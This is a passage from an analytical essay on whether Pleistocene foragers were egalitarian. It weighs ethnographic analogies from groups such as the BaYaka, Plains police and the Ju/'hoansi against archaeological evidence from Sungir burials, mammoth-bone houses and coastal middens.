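The book's main question is how people became stuck in one arrangement. Science News reports that Graeber and Wengrow cannot yet answer it, and Knight finds their suggestion, that people came to confuse care with domination, too vague to count as an explanation. He offers one based on marriage. In many African foraging societies, a young wife stays in her mother's camp, and her husband has to supply meat or leave. Knight argues that where husbands could take their wives away for good, women lost their means of escape and social life in general became more fixed. He at least identifies who lost the ability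 to leave, but his account would explain permanent authority over wives more directly than permanent rule by chiefs.

### The BaYaka in village and forest

The BaYaka are a tropical case. They are several groups of Congo Basin foragers who live on both sides of the border between the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. Padilla-Iglesias visited them in 2023, expecting to find one fixed type of society. In February they were living in large gatherings near villages, where they fished and grew manioc. When the rains returned a few months later, they split into groups of fewer than 15 and went into the forest for honey, caterpillars and mushrooms. If someone asks who leads a camp, a BaYaka will often reply "Mouanga or Pela?", meaning "dry or wet season?"

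Their rituals also change with the season. SAPIENS's *How Societies Morph With the Seasons*, an earlier version of the same essay, describes how the Ejengi ritual unites hundreds of people in the dry season but only close relatives and friends in the wet. Eboka, which commemorates a dead relative, takes place only in the dry season. Padilla-Iglesias finds no set pattern across societies, because the Nambikwara held their largest rituals in the wet season. But both peoples held these rituals when most people were together. Graeber and Wengrow's *Unfreezing the Ice Age* also describes the gatherings of the Inuit and the Kwakiutl as ritual seasons. Large gatherings seem to coincide with large rituals much more consistently than with strong authority.

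Padilla-Iglesias writes that BaYaka leadership changes with the season but does not explain who gains power or what they can make others do. The change in group size is much better documented. *Gender differences in BaYaka forager sleep-wake patterns in forest and village contexts* describes BaYaka who spend half the year in forest camps of 7 to 43 people and the other half in a village community of about 200. In the village they have their own neighbourhood beside Bondongo fisher-farmers, with whom they trade forest products or labour for garden produce and manufactured goods.

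The BaYaka do not seem to have acquired chiefs by living in a larger group. According to *Sharing and caring*, they dislike status differences and avoid talking about a successful hunt until long afterwards. A hunter who sought public recognition would face rough joking, and anyone who had not received a share would call him stingy. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study of two villages on the Motaba river, reports that the BaYaka recognise a right to demand a share of what others have. They regard their farming neighbours as hierarchical people who accumulate wealth.

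The village community is more than four times as large as the biggest of those forest camps, yet its members still appear to resist rank. A change in group size therefore doesn't by itself show a change in power. Authority could still shift modestly with the season. To detect this, a fieldworker would have to record, in both the village and the forest, who gives instructions and what happens to people who ignore them.

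### Police who had to live with their neighbours

The Plains police had far more power than any BaYaka leader, and an ordinary hunter acting alone had little chance against them. An observer of the Assiniboine in the 1850s reported that a camp of 200 tents would have 50 or 60 police, who lived together in a headquarters tent. The camp gave them meat and tobacco. He saw them kill two men and severely thrash many others for disrupting the hunt.

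Rough parity can survive having police if other people can act together to stop them. MacLeod emphasises that the Plains peoples had no army separate from the population, because every able-bodied man was a warrior with his own weapons. If each of the 200 tents had one such man, the police would have faced 140 or 150 others. The police also depended on the camp's support.

One man could sometimes make the Cheyenne police hesitate. Around 1870, a southern Cheyenne warrior who had scouted for the whites refused several summonses to a tribal ceremony. When the police came for him, he held a rifle and warned that he would shoot to kill. They talked it over and withdrew. People said he was the only man who had ever frightened off a band of police.

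Lowie believed that rotation also restrained the police, because men who held coercive power one year would be subject to it the next. Wengrow and Graeber repeat the point. If nine societies took equal turns, each member would police the others for one year and live under their authority for the next eight, so he would have good reason not to set a brutal example.

MacLeod's survey shows that policing varied a great deal. Nine Crow societies took turns as police, but they followed no definite rule, and one of them, the Foxes, once kept the role for several years as a tribute to its members' bravery. Among the Mandan, the Hidatsa and the Arikara, policing appears to have belonged to a single society, the Black Mouths. The Iowa had fourteen permanent police, two for each of their seven civil chiefs. Many police therefore could not expect to change places with the people they punished.

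Some tribes had other safeguards. Police generally answered to civil chiefs, and the head chief of the Crow could veto their council's decisions. The Ponca might punish the leader of a hunt for bad judgement. Many tribes partly repaid offenders who accepted their punishment, which probably made revenge less likely. Among the Wahpeton Dakota, a policeman who killed someone went through the same ordeal as a murderer and could lose his life. The Iowa protected their police much more. The relatives of a man killed by police could not take revenge, and if someone complained about a punishment, the police tied him to a post in public and each struck him.

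*The Black Mouth Society and Governance on the Great Plains* argues that, before colonial rule, the Mandan and Hidatsa police kept order without abusing their power. The society admitted middle-aged men only after a long probation and by unanimous consent, which helped exclude men who might misuse the office. Careful selection could partly replace rotation, but people then rely more on the character of the police and less on their own ability to resist them.

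Seasonal police could also act outside their season. In winter, when the southern Cheyenne lived in small, scattered camps, some bands did not want to travel to ceremonies. Police forced them to come or punished them for staying away, often by destroying their tents and killing their horses. This does not fit Lowie's statement that police were unnecessary once the tribe dispersed. The freedom to leave protected people much less if the police could follow them. In most tribes, the power of the warrior societies to make and enforce rules also grew over time, according to an encyclopedia of the Great Plains from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln.

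The balance of power among armed men also did little for women. *Sioux Indian Courts* reports that a man who kept breaking the hunting rules could lose his place as a hunter and have to do women's menial work, which people considered much worse than death. When the Hidatsa built a fort in 1862, the Black Mouths ordered the women to do the work, and their chief, Poor-Wolf, knocked several of them down with his tomahawk for disobeying. Another policeman fired gunpowder into the back of a woman who refused to fetch poles. Her relatives were furious, but peacemakers carrying a sacred pipe stopped the quarrel.

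## Whether recent foragers can stand in for Pleistocene ones

The third premise, that people in the Pleistocene lived in much the same way as recent mobile foragers, depends on an analogy between the two, because nobody observed how Pleistocene bands dealt with bullies.

The crudest form of the analogy treats one living people as a surviving piece of the past. McCall and Widerquist, in *The Evolution of Equality*, trace it partly to the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who from the 1950s compared primates, mostly baboons, with human foragers. Washburn had good information on the primates but little on the foragers, so his approach encouraged fieldwork among foragers. Researchers looked for isolated peoples, assuming that farming neighbours had disturbed these groups least since the Pleistocene. But isolated societies also change, and few of these peoples turned out to have been isolated.

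A more careful version of the argument is that if people who move often and store little are equal wherever anthropologists have met them, and there is a good explanation for this, then Pleistocene people who lived the same way were probably equal too. Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, thinks researchers should reconstruct the past trait by trait, for a stated time and place, and that looking for a single type of ancestral society is pointless. The argument from mobility and storage does not assume that the Ju/'hoansi have stayed unchanged since the Pleistocene, but it does assume that nothing else affecting equality has changed. It also cannot show how many Pleistocene people moved often and stored little.

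Critics of the analogy have to show that recent foragers differ from earlier ones in ways that affect equality. Some differences would make recent foragers look more equal than their predecessors, and others less equal.

### Whether farmers took the good land

One objection, the marginal habitat hypothesis, is that recent foragers look more equal than their predecessors were because farmers, who had the numbers to take the land they wanted, left them only deserts, tundra and deep forest. Anthropologists would then have met foragers mainly where food was too scarce for large settlements and ranks. Earlier foragers also had richer places, and some of them may have had chiefs for the same reasons as the peoples of the Northwest Coast.

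Researchers have tested it with satellite estimates of net primary productivity, the amount of new plant growth in a year. The early tests used a standard sample of 186 societies, chosen to represent the world's cultures with little overlap. Of these, 36 are forager societies, and most of the rest are gardeners, farmers and herders. Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe published the best-known test in 2007, two years after Marlowe reported a similar one.

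| Test | Foragers | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe, all climates | 572 | 788 | Statistically significant |
| Marlowe, warm climates only | 848 | 869 | Not significant |
| Porter and Marlowe, all climates | 600 | 737 | Not significant |

The figures are average plant growth in grams per square metre per year. Porter and Marlowe rejected the marginal habitat hypothesis. A blog post, *living on edge* (2006), quotes them attributing the small gap they found mainly to foragers in the cold far north, where farming is not feasible. Since nobody could farm there, farmers cannot have taken better land from those foragers.

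But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two groups were equally productive. The foragers' average was 19 per cent lower, and productivity varied enormously within both groups. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 grams in the foragers' favour to 300 grams against them.

Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues (2019), in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, repeated the test with better data. They corrected the map positions of 28 societies, used fifteen years of satellite records instead of five, and measured both the average and the most productive land within 15 and 120 kilometres of each society. Land productivity did not differ significantly among foragers, gardeners and intensive farmers, while herders had the poorest land. But their main model adjusted for rainfall and latitude.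 If farmers had pushed foragers into dry country, adjusting for rainfall would hide part of the effect.

A larger study found the opposite. Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, drew on an atlas of more than a thousand societies and found significantly lower plant productivity where people depended on agriculture for less than 16 per cent of their living. The difference remained after they controlled for language family and continent. But their cut-off, as they describe it, is based only on dependence on agriculture, so they may have counted some herders as foragers. They themselves doubt that plant productivity is a suitable test.

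Their scepticism is justified, because plant growth is a poor guide to how much food people can get. A rainforest produces a huge amount of plant matter, but most of it is wood and leaves, and much of the edible part is poisonous, widely scattered or high in the canopy. The measure also excludes fish, which many ranked foragers depended on. Only seven of the 36 forager societies in the standard sample had more than about one person per square mile, and six of those seven relied on fishing.

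Farming makes the comparison harder still. Medupe and colleagues found that intensive farmers often lived in dry places, and suggest that they usually had a river or another lasting source of water. The Pokomo of Kenya, for example, irrigated fields in semi-desert along the Tana, the country's largest river. Satellite scores could therefore be similar for a forager's desert and the dry land around a rich irrigated farm.

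The measure still has some value. Cunningham and colleagues found that foragers lived more densely where plants grew more. With each extra 500 grams of growth, the odds that a forager society belonged to a higher density class nearly tripled. Marlowe argues that a rainforest usually holds more food in total than a savanna, even though a smaller share of its plant matter is edible.

More seriously, these tests mostly leave out industrial societies, which now occupy many of the best places. Suppose foragers once lived in ten valleys, scored for quality from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with an average of 5.5. An expanding state takes the valleys scoring 8, 9 and 10. Gardeners take 2, 4 and 6, and foragers keep 1, 3, 5 and 7. The gardeners' valleys and the foragers' valleys now both average 4. A researcher who compares them will find no difference, although the foragers have lost the three best valleys.

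Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their sample underrepresents the great river valleys, such as those of the Nile, the Ganges and the Yangtze, and includes no foragers from the rich southern coast of South Africa, where early *Homo sapiens* may have survived a period of harsh climate. They doubt that foragers in tropical Africa often lived at high densities, partly because tropical seas are less productive than colder ones. But this argument does not apply to South Africa's southern coast, which lies outside the tropics.

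The Ju/'hoansi live on poor land even by forager standards. The most productive land near them yields about a third of what the model of Cunningham and colleagues predicts for foragers at that latitude, which makes them an extreme outlier. Writers use the Ju/'hoansi as a model of the past more often than any other group. If McCall and Widerquist are right that unreliable food encourages strict sharing and levelling, relying on them would make the past look more equal than it was, even if foragers as a whole had kept a fair share of good land.

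Marlowe points out that farmers cannot have driven Aboriginal Australians into the desert, since there were no farmers on the continent before about 1800. But Australia also had rich places, and Singh and Glowacki list the peoples of the Murray River and south-west Victoria among settled foragers with large groups and inequality. A researcher who looked only at the desert would miss these ranked societies, which developed on a continent without farmers.

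### The Kalahari debate

Few recent foragers lived apart from farmers, herders and traders. In the 1980s, anthropologists known as revisionists argued that contact with these groups had shaped the features that others took to be ancient. Edwin Wilmsen made the best-known case in his 1989 book *Land Filled with Flies*. He argued that the San had long belonged to a regional economy of herding and trade, and that many of them foraged because they had ended up at the bottom of it.

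Solway and Lee (1990), in *Foragers, Genuine or Spurious?*, replied that evidence of trade does not prove a loss of independence. They compared two San groups. One depended heavily on its Bantu-speaking neighbours, but the other had remained largely autonomous until recently. They used the phrase "Coke Bottle in the Kalahari" to mock the idea that any outside goods must transform a society. Three years later, Lee and Guenther (1993), in *Problems in Kalahari Historical Ethnography and the Tolerance of Error*, still described "two radically different views" of the !Kung, one of an old but adaptable way of life and the other of a people shaped by a long association with overlords.

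If Wilmsen was right, the San could have been equal partly because they were poor and their neighbours prevented them from acquiring herds, and earlier San might have been less equal. If Solway and Lee were right, some San remained independent long enough to be useful evidence, although researchers would need to establish each group's history separately.

Contact with outsiders can also make foragers less equal. The Lanoh of Malaysia competed more for leadership after they moved into larger communities, and Hadza with more outside contact were more willing to accept a smaller share of food. Cash and store-bought goods are also easier to keep from neighbours than the meat of a large animal. In such cases, recent foragers would look less equal than their predecessors.

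### !Kung leaders before the 1950s

The best evidence that contact made the Ju/'hoansi more equal comes from early accounts of their leaders. Singh and Glowacki cite two, by Fourie in 1928 and Lorna Marshall in 1965. Both writers suggested that leadership was hereditary and restricted to men, with succession rules that varied by area, and both reported that people regarded the leader as the true owner of the waterhole. Marshall added that visitors were expected to ask him before taking water.

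Fourie and Marshall differed about how much power the leader had. Fourie wrote that he had "considerable influence in the life of the community". Marshall found that leaders in the Nyae Nyae area in the 1950s had no coercive authority and voiced whatever the group had agreed.

Between these accounts, the Ju/'hoansi lost much of their independence. Bantu-speaking herders moved into their country in the 1920s. Tswana headmen took control of !Kung territory with state support, and many families came to depend on Tswana and Herero patrons. The Ju/'hoansi's named landholding groups, whose members married outsiders, also declined. So did the *choma*, a six-week initiation that drew young men from 100 kilometres away or more. Lee guessed that a large one might have brought together more than 200 people.

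The Ju/'hoansi were probably less equal in the early twentieth century than when Lee met them in the 1960s. A hereditary office does not fit the usual anthropological definition of an egalitarian society. But nothing in these accounts resembles the Calusa king, and influence is much less than the power to compel people. Fourie also wrote in the decade when the herders arrived, so contact may already have affected the leaders he described.

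The waterhole matters most for rough parity, because in dry country an owner who could turn a thirsty family away would have had great power over them. If he always had to agree and asking was only good manners, he would have had little more than a host's standing. The rule that visitors should ask fits both cases, so one would need to know whether owners ever refused and what happened when they did.

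Other foragers lost similar institutions. A standard database lists the Eastern Pomo of California and the Copper Inuit of Arctic Canada as having no clans or lineages, but Singh and Glowacki cite researchers who thought both peoples once had more elaborate kinship systems. Clans are not necessarily unequal, but they can hold land and exclude outsiders, so losing them may have made these peoples look simpler and more open than they had been.

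### Foragers who ate farmers' food

Some rainforest peoples depended so much on farmers that it is doubtful whether they should count as foragers. By one estimate, the Mbuti got 60 per cent of their calories by exchange with farmers. Many Mbuti speak only the Bantu language of their neighbours, for whom they work in return for food. Porter and Marlowe classed foraging peoples who got more than half their food by trade as gardeners. If the 60 per cent estimate is right, the Mbuti would be gardeners under this rule, although Woodburn included them among his six immediate-return societies.

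Exchange with farmers probably helped to keep the Mbuti equal. A person who can work for a villager in return for food depends less on the best hunter in camp and can leave more easily after a quarrel. Pleistocene foragers had no farmers to work for, so a camp leader might have had more power over them. But a farmer can also deal through one favoured man, who gains influence by controlling the supply. The equalising effect is more likely, but we can't be sure without records of who handled the exchanges.

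Trade could also make people mobile. The Penan of Borneo, who had a reputation as extremely primitive hunters and gatherers, seem to have lived in small, mobile groups partly to collect rattan, beeswax and edible birds' nests for Chinese traders. Singh and Glowacki suggest that other foragers may have become mobile to escape political domination, as some herders did. If so, some of the best examples of mobile, egalitarian life are responses to markets and states that did not exist in the Pleistocene.

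The Hadza are a better case for the analogy. They have had iron for perhaps 500 years, Maasai expansion reduced their numbers, and the ivory trade killed many of the elephants around them. But they kept their own language, and Marlowe thinks contact changed them surprisingly little over the past century.

### Bows, poison and iron

Marlowe considers technology a greater obstacle to the analogy than habitat or contact. Most recent foragers have iron, and many hunt with bows and poisoned arrows. The oldest solid evidence he gives for both bows and arrow poison is about 11,000 years old, although small stone points suggest that people may have used bows 65,000 to 70,000 years ago. Wooden spears date back about 400,000 years.

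These weapons could have made recent foragers more equal than their predecessors. Hadza men leave one another alone partly because any of them can kill from a distance. People who had only spears may have found it harder to threaten a strong man without help. But they could still have attacked him in a group or while he slept, so the bow probably strengthened a rough equality among men that already existed.

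Better tools could also have made foragers less equal by producing more surplus. Weirs, nets and smokehouses, for example, let people build up stores that someone can control. Marlowe considers higher productivity the main difference to adjust for when extrapolating from recent foragers to much earlier ones. Where surplus supports rank, earlier people with simpler tools would have been more equal.

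In his view, foragers without bows are the best comparison for people who lived more than 100,000 years ago, which leaves only Australians and Tasmanians. In much of Australia, old men had more wives and far higher status than young men. Among the Tiwi of northern Australia, up to 70 per cent of married men could have more than one wife. A researcher who relied on foragers without bows would therefore picture a more unequal past, at least between old and young men, than one who started with the Hadza.

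### How a sample can build in its conclusion

To model earlier periods, researchers have to leave some recent foragers out of their samples. Marlowe began with 478 societies, almost all of which got less than a tenth of their diet from domesticated food. He dropped mounted hunters, because nobody rode horses then, and foragers in very cold climates, because modern humans reached such places only in the last 30,000 years. This left about 180 societies, which typically moved camp seven times a year, compared with five in the full sample.

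Neither of those rules refers to equality, and both rest on independent evidence about the past. Marlowe's advice to exclude complex foragers as well is more contentious. He thought their unusual societies depended on seasonal runs of fish such as salmon, which make it worthwhile to store food and build weirs and smokehouses. So he considered these societies a poor guide to periods before such technology existed. But settled foragers elsewhere lived on gazelles, wild cereals or mammoths.

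Boehm's database of 150 societies leaves out complex foragers too. *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux* (2014), a study of warfare, is likewise limited to 21 nomadic societies from the standard sample of 186.

Excluding settled societies from a sample of recent foragers can mislead. Suppose the sample has 80 mobile societies and 20 settled ones, and that 72 of the mobile societies (90 per cent) and 4 of the settled ones (20 per cent) are egalitarian. The full sample is then 76 per cent egalitarian. A researcher who removes the settled societies as unsuitable will find 90 per cent and may conclude that nearly all Pleistocene societies were egalitarian.

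That conclusion assumes that everyone in the Pleistocene was mobile. If *m* is the share of Pleistocene societies that were mobile, and each kind of society was as equal then as it is in the sample, the expected share of egalitarian societies is

$$E = 0.9m + 0.2(1-m)$$

*E* is 90 per cent if every society was mobile and 55 per cent if only half were. Adding another hundred mobile societies to the sample would make the figure of 0.9 more precise but would not help estimate *m*.

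Excluding settled foragers is reasonable if there is independent evidence that they did not exist in the period under study. Lee says that nothing like the stockaded villages of the Northwest Coast appears before farming. His argument depends on how likely such villages were to leave remains that archaeologists could find. If the exclusion is wrong, it makes Pleistocene people look more equal than they were. Including every settled forager could make them look less equal than they were, because some settled foragers' ways of life may have developed only in the Holocene.

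### Similar patterns on several continents

The best defence of the analogy is that mobile foragers who had little or no contact with one another lived in similar ways. Across Marlowe's full sample, local groups cluster around 30 people, and their size does not correlate with the amount of plant matter in their habitat. The typical group has 25 members in the Old World and 35 in the Americas. Most foragers trace kinship through both parents, which gives them relatives in many camps, and couples may live with either side's family. Foragers share large game widely outside the household. Boehm adds that nomadic foragers in very different places all dislike being bossed about.

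This makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of Kalahari history. Australian foragers had no farming neighbours before the colonial period, yet many also lived in small, mobile groups. Contact with farmers therefore cannot be the only reason people live this way.

Researchers cannot treat every society as a separate piece of evidence, because neighbouring peoples may resemble one another through shared ancestry or copied customs, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. Ten related desert peoples might amount to only two or three independent cases. Marlowe had no satisfactory family tree for his societies, so for some relationships he took the reasonable but rough precaution of checking whether they held in both the Old World and the Americas.

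Group sizes also varied widely around the averages. In 1964, the nine !Kung camps Lee recorded had between 9 and 117 residents. Mbuti bow hunters lived in camps of about 36 people, while net hunters' camps averaged 150. The Arrernte of central Australia gathered from all over their country for ceremonies that lasted more than four months. Some small-scale foragers also had coercive leaders. Singh and Glowacki mention foragers near the Bering Strait, and the Khanti of western Siberia, whose shamans and elders reportedly used poor people "like slaves".

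The similarities are therefore stronger evidence for small groups, frequent movement and wide sharing than for equality in general. They are better evidence for rough equality among adult men than for equality between old and young or between men and women, since Australian elders often had authority over younger men.

Mobile foragers might also have inherited their similar customs from a common ancestral society, as Boehm's argument suggests, or developed them separately because they lived under similar conditions. Inheritance would be direct evidence that the customs are old. If the customs arose separately, they would show only that people tend to become equal when they live in small camps, move often and store little, and they would be as old as those conditions.

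Singh and Glowacki use the same kind of reasoning to reach a different conclusion. Unrelated foragers on several continents also developed large settlements and ranks where food was dense and reliable, so Singh and Glowacki expect Pleistocene people in such places to have done the same. Supporters of both models can accept that mobile camps tended towards equality and rich settlements often towards rank, but they disagree about how many Pleistocene people lived in each. Researchers cannot estimate that number from recent foragers, because farmers and states had already taken over many of the river valleys and coasts where settled foragers were most likely to have lived.

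## What graves, houses and coastal sites show about the Pleistocene

The rest of the evidence comes from Pleistocene graves, the remains of houses, and the bones and shells left from meals. Nearly all the elaborate graves and large buildings come from the Upper Palaeolithic of Europe and Russia, which lasted from about 45,000 to 11,500 years ago. The African sites in this debate belong to the Middle Stone Age and are mostly between 130,000 and 40,000 years old. They contain plenty of food remains but hardly any graves.

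### The graves at Sungir

Between 1957 and 1977, archaeologists excavated a large camp at Sungir, on the outskirts of Vladimir, Russia. Its graves are about 34,000 years old, according to *Diversity and differential disposal of the dead at Sunghir* (Trinkaus and Buzhilova, 2018). Older publications often give later dates, probably because museums had treated the bones with glues and preservatives that distorted the radiocarbon results. A few European burials may be older, but the archaeologist Natasha Reynolds calls Sungir the earliest very elaborate one in Europe, as quoted in *A New Twist to an Extravagant Early-Human Burial Site* (Washington University in St. Louis).

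One grave at Sunghir held a man of 35 to 45 with about 3,000 mammoth-ivory beads, 25 ivory arm bands and a dozen pierced fox teeth across his forehead. In another, two children of about 12 and 10 lay head to head. Archaeology Magazine's *Scholars Analyze Russia's Sunghir Burials* (2018) reports that both were boys, though archaeologists had long thought one was a girl. The older boy had about 5,000 beads and a belt of more than 250 fox teeth, and the younger had about 5,400 beads. Beside them lay 16 ivory spears up to nearly two and a half metres long, along with animal carvings, ivory discs and an adult's thigh bone packed with red ochre. The next richest burials of the period have 600 or 700 beads.

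In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, Wengrow and Graeber cite an estimate that the Sungir beads alone took 10,000 hours to make. That is about 45 minutes a bead, or four months of work for ten people carving eight hours every day. The carvers need not have made all the beads for the funerals. The beads were probably part of the clothing, and excavators also found clusters of them in the camp's debris, apparently from discarded clothes. A family could have accumulated such clothes over many years.

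Other people at Sungir were treated with much less care after death. One adult's bone was found loose among the camp debris, with no sign of ceremony. Elaborate burials were also rare elsewhere. Archaeology Magazine's *Early Human Burials Were Mostly Simple* (2013) describes a study of 85 Upper Palaeolithic burials. Most were plain, and they held more men than women and few children. Riel-Salvatore, one of the study's two authors, warned in CU Connections against using exceptional graves to characterise the whole period.

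Even a plain grave was unusual. D'Errico and Vanhaeren, in *Upper Palaeolithic Mortuary Practices* (2015), count at least 195 burials from 61 European sites, with 70 per cent of them in France and Italy. The dated burials fall into three clusters between 35,000 and 12,000 years ago, separated by gaps of at least 2,000 years. Over the whole span, 195 burials average fewer than one per century for the entire continent. Most of the dead must have ended up where archaeologists cannot find them.

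### Inherited rank or unusual bodies

A boy of ten cannot have earned a rich burial through years of good hunting, so some archaeologists conclude that he was born to it. Randall White interpreted Sungir as evidence of hereditary ranking. Trinkaus draws a looser conclusion in Archaeology Magazine's *Alternative Deathstyles*, that people there were born into particular roles. Such a role need not have carried any authority. The burial may also reflect the standing of the adults who arranged it more than that of the boys, since a respected hunter could give his child a lavish funeral without holding any position the child would have inherited.

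Wengrow and Graeber consider inherited rank the least likely explanation. They point out that many of the people in these graves had strikingly unusual bodies. The younger Sungir boy had short, bowed thigh bones. At Dolní Věstonice, in the Czech Republic, mourners laid two young men with elaborate headdresses on either side of a third person, who had a congenital deformity. Graves in Italy held a person with dwarfism and an exceptionally tall person. A hereditary elite is very unlikely to have included so many people like this. Wengrow and Graeber suggest that others saw them as both exalted and dangerous. Survivors pinned some bodies down with wood, stones or mammoth shoulder blades, and may have meant the ornaments to contain the dead as well as honour them.

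Trinkaus and Buzhilova count marked abnormalities in about a third of the sufficiently well-preserved skeletons from burials of around Sungir's time. This is weaker support than it seems because, as they note, abnormal skeletons are common among Pleistocene fossils generally, including those of people nobody buried. A hard life could therefore account for much of the figure. They also count the Sungir man as abnormal, although apart from the cut to the neck that killed him, they find nothing remarkable in his skeleton for a man of his age. A fair test would compare abnormalities in rich graves, plain graves and scattered bones from the same region and period.

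Wengrow and Graeber also suggest that the ordinary-looking skeletons may belong to people who were exceptional in ways that bones do not show. No skeleton could count against this suggestion, so it adds little to their case. Their more useful point is that a society can give a few people extraordinary treatment without having a ruling class. The two explanations are compatible, because a ranked society could also have given special burials to unusual people.

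### Whether the grave goods were riches

D'Errico and Vanhaeren propose testing for inequality by comparing the objects in a grave with what people lost or threw away nearby, rather than by judging how impressive the grave looks. If a privileged group controlled certain valuables, those objects should be made of rare materials, or take a lot of time or special skill to produce, and they should be common in a few graves but rare in the debris of ordinary camps. Everyday ornaments should be made of local materials.

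D'Errico and Vanhaeren object that White did not compare the ornaments in the Sungir graves with those from living sites. Clusters of beads from discarded clothing suggest that ivory beads were not confined to the graves, though they do not show how evenly people owned them. In two other burials of the same broad period, in Portugal and Italy, the ornaments resemble those from contemporary living sites. Grave goods also vary by region. Italian burials have seashells and red deer teeth, while those farther north and east have fox teeth and ivory. D'Errico and Vanhaeren take this variation as a sign that the goods reflected local culture more than rank.

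A much later grave, at Saint-Germain-la-Rivière in south-west France, meets the test better. About 19,000 years ago, people buried a young woman there under a structure of stone slabs, with a bison skull, tools and 71 pierced red deer canines. Red deer were then almost absent from the region, and Wengrow and Graeber report that the teeth came from stags hunted some 300 kilometres away. Few of the teeth are pairs from the same animal, and most are from young stags, so people seem to have selected them. Ornaments from the layers where people lived were mostly local and included stone imitations of animal teeth. Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2005), in *Grave goods from the Saint-Germain-la-Rivière burial*, conclude that the woman may have belonged to a privileged group.

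The contrast between the 71 teeth in one grave and their scarcity everywhere else is good evidence of unequal wealth, but it does not show whether the woman's group could give anyone orders. Distance alone would not support the claim of unequal wealth, because gifts can travel far among people who are roughly equal. Ju/'hoansi, for example, have exchange partners up to 200 kilometres away.

D'Errico and Vanhaeren consider only one other burial well supported, that of a three-year-old at La Madeleine, also in France, from the very end of the Pleistocene. About 1,500 shell beads decorated the child's clothes. Many were tiny versions of adult beads, and most of the shells came from the Atlantic coast some 200 kilometres away. The researchers think the child may have inherited rank, but they also allow that the ornaments may have marked all children as a separate social grade.

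The archaeologist Brian Hayden makes a broader case for inequality in *Foragers or « Feasters ? »*. He lists eleven kinds of evidence, including food storage, feasting, rich child burials and materials from up to 600 kilometres away, and argues that they occur together in regions with abundant food, such as the foothills of south-west France. He calls the societies in these regions transegalitarian, meaning that ambitious people competed through private wealth, gifts and debts but usually could not make their position permanent. He says he has never claimed that these societies must have had fixed classes.

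Hayden's argument depends heavily on personal objects that take a lot of work to make. He reasons that people have little reason to spend weeks on a beautiful necklace if anyone can demand it, so foragers who make many such things must have limits on sharing. He knows that Australian desert foragers imported shells from distant coasts, but older men kept these hidden as the common property of a ritual group. The beadwork of the !Kung is harder to reconcile with his argument. He attributes it to centuries of contact with herders, which may be right, but other archaeologists could use contact to dismiss some of his own ethnographic parallels.

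Hayden also interprets fine ornaments in ordinary camps in the opposite way from d'Errico and Vanhaeren. He treats them as evidence of private wealth, while d'Errico and Vanhaeren treat them as evidence against a privileged group. They disagree less than it seems, because they are testing for different things. Widespread ornaments make it less likely that a closed elite monopolised them, but they are consistent with a society in which many people competed for standing, or one in which everyone simply liked wearing beads.

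*The dawn of some things* (2023) finds hints of inequality by age, sex and ability in the Upper Palaeolithic, but no convincing proof of hereditary ranks or of the major seasonal changes in politics that Wengrow and Graeber propose. It attributes this to conditions in Ice Age Europe, where equality worked best because people were few, moved often and faced an unstable climate. Hayden's rich foothills might have been exceptions. The best-supported conclusion is that a few Europeans received lavish burials about 34,000 years ago, and that by 19,000 years ago some had far more valuable possessions than others. Inherited rank is possible in both cases.

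### Mammoth-bone houses and Göbekli Tepe

Between 18,000 and 12,000 years ago, people south of the ice sheets, from Kraków to Kyiv, built round houses on frames of mammoth tusks and bones. Some builders arranged the bones in patterns with no structural purpose. The archaeologist Olga Soffer called the houses the Pleistocene's version of "public works or monumental architecture". Similar settlements on the Russian Plain had storage installations, as well as amber and seashells from far away. The larger settlements were probably cold-season camps.

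A builder would have needed help to gather and lift the bones, but that help didn't necessarily require a ruler to organize it. The Inuit also had large winter houses, and their winter leaders could persuade people but not command them. Food stores suggest inequality more strongly than the houses do, because a family that controls the winter's food can bargain with it. It would help to know whether each household had its own store or the whole camp shared.

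Around 9000 BC, just after the Pleistocene ended, people who seem to have lived entirely by hunting and gathering began to build stone enclosures at Göbekli Tepe, in south-east Turkey, with carved pillars more than five metres high. The economists Daron Acemoğlu and James Robinson infer that these foragers had a complex social hierarchy before they took up farming. Wengrow and Graeber reply that the builders gathered when herds of gazelle came down to the plain, and that they filled in each enclosure with the remains of feasts after a fairly short time. Any hierarchy behind the work could have been equally short-lived.

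The size of a monument shows the total labour it took, but not how many people worked at once. Foragers built a huge earth mound at Poverty Point in Louisiana about 3,260 years ago. Singh and Glowacki cite an estimate that 2,000 labourers, supported by 1,000 other people, finished it in under three months. If the labourers worked for 90 days, their work came to 180,000 days. A hundred people working 30 days a year could have done the same work in 60 years, with far less need for direction.

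A project built as quickly as Poverty Point needed somebody to organise it, but that person may not have been able to force others to take part. The Plains police show that foragers could accept harsh authority for a particular task and a limited time. People can also cooperate on a large scale without leaving much trace of how they organised themselves. Some 400,000 years ago, well before *Homo sapiens*, hunters in Europe killed bison in large numbers on at least two occasions, and few people would infer from this that they had chiefs.

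### The diverse histories model

The European graves and houses cover only the last part of the Late Pleistocene. Singh and Glowacki accept that most of this evidence is younger than about 35,000 years and that its meaning is disputed, but their diverse histories model covers the whole period from 129,000 years ago. Under this model, some people lived in large, settled communities, some had inherited ranks, some took part in projects with hundreds or thousands of others, and some managed wild plants and animals. Many others lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands, as in the older model. Singh and Glowacki suspect that societies then varied at least about as much as recent forager societies do.

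Recent foragers often settle down and form social ranks where food is dense and reliable. People in the Late Pleistocene also used such places, and they were mentally much like people today. Singh and Glowacki therefore see little reason to doubt that large, settled or hierarchical societies existed by at least 120,000 years ago.

Archaeologists have direct evidence for the second step, that people used rich places. Singh and Glowacki map 27 Middle Stone Age sites where people used dense, reliable foods from the sea or rivers. Four have shell middens, which are nearly solid heaps of discarded shell. The oldest middens, on the southern African coast, date from about 130,000 years ago. All 21 coastal sites in one review had shellfish, eight had sea mammals, eight had seabirds and five had fish. People at three South African caves regularly ate adult fur seals. Pinnacle Point, on the same coast,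 had so many white mussels that people probably had to plan their collecting.

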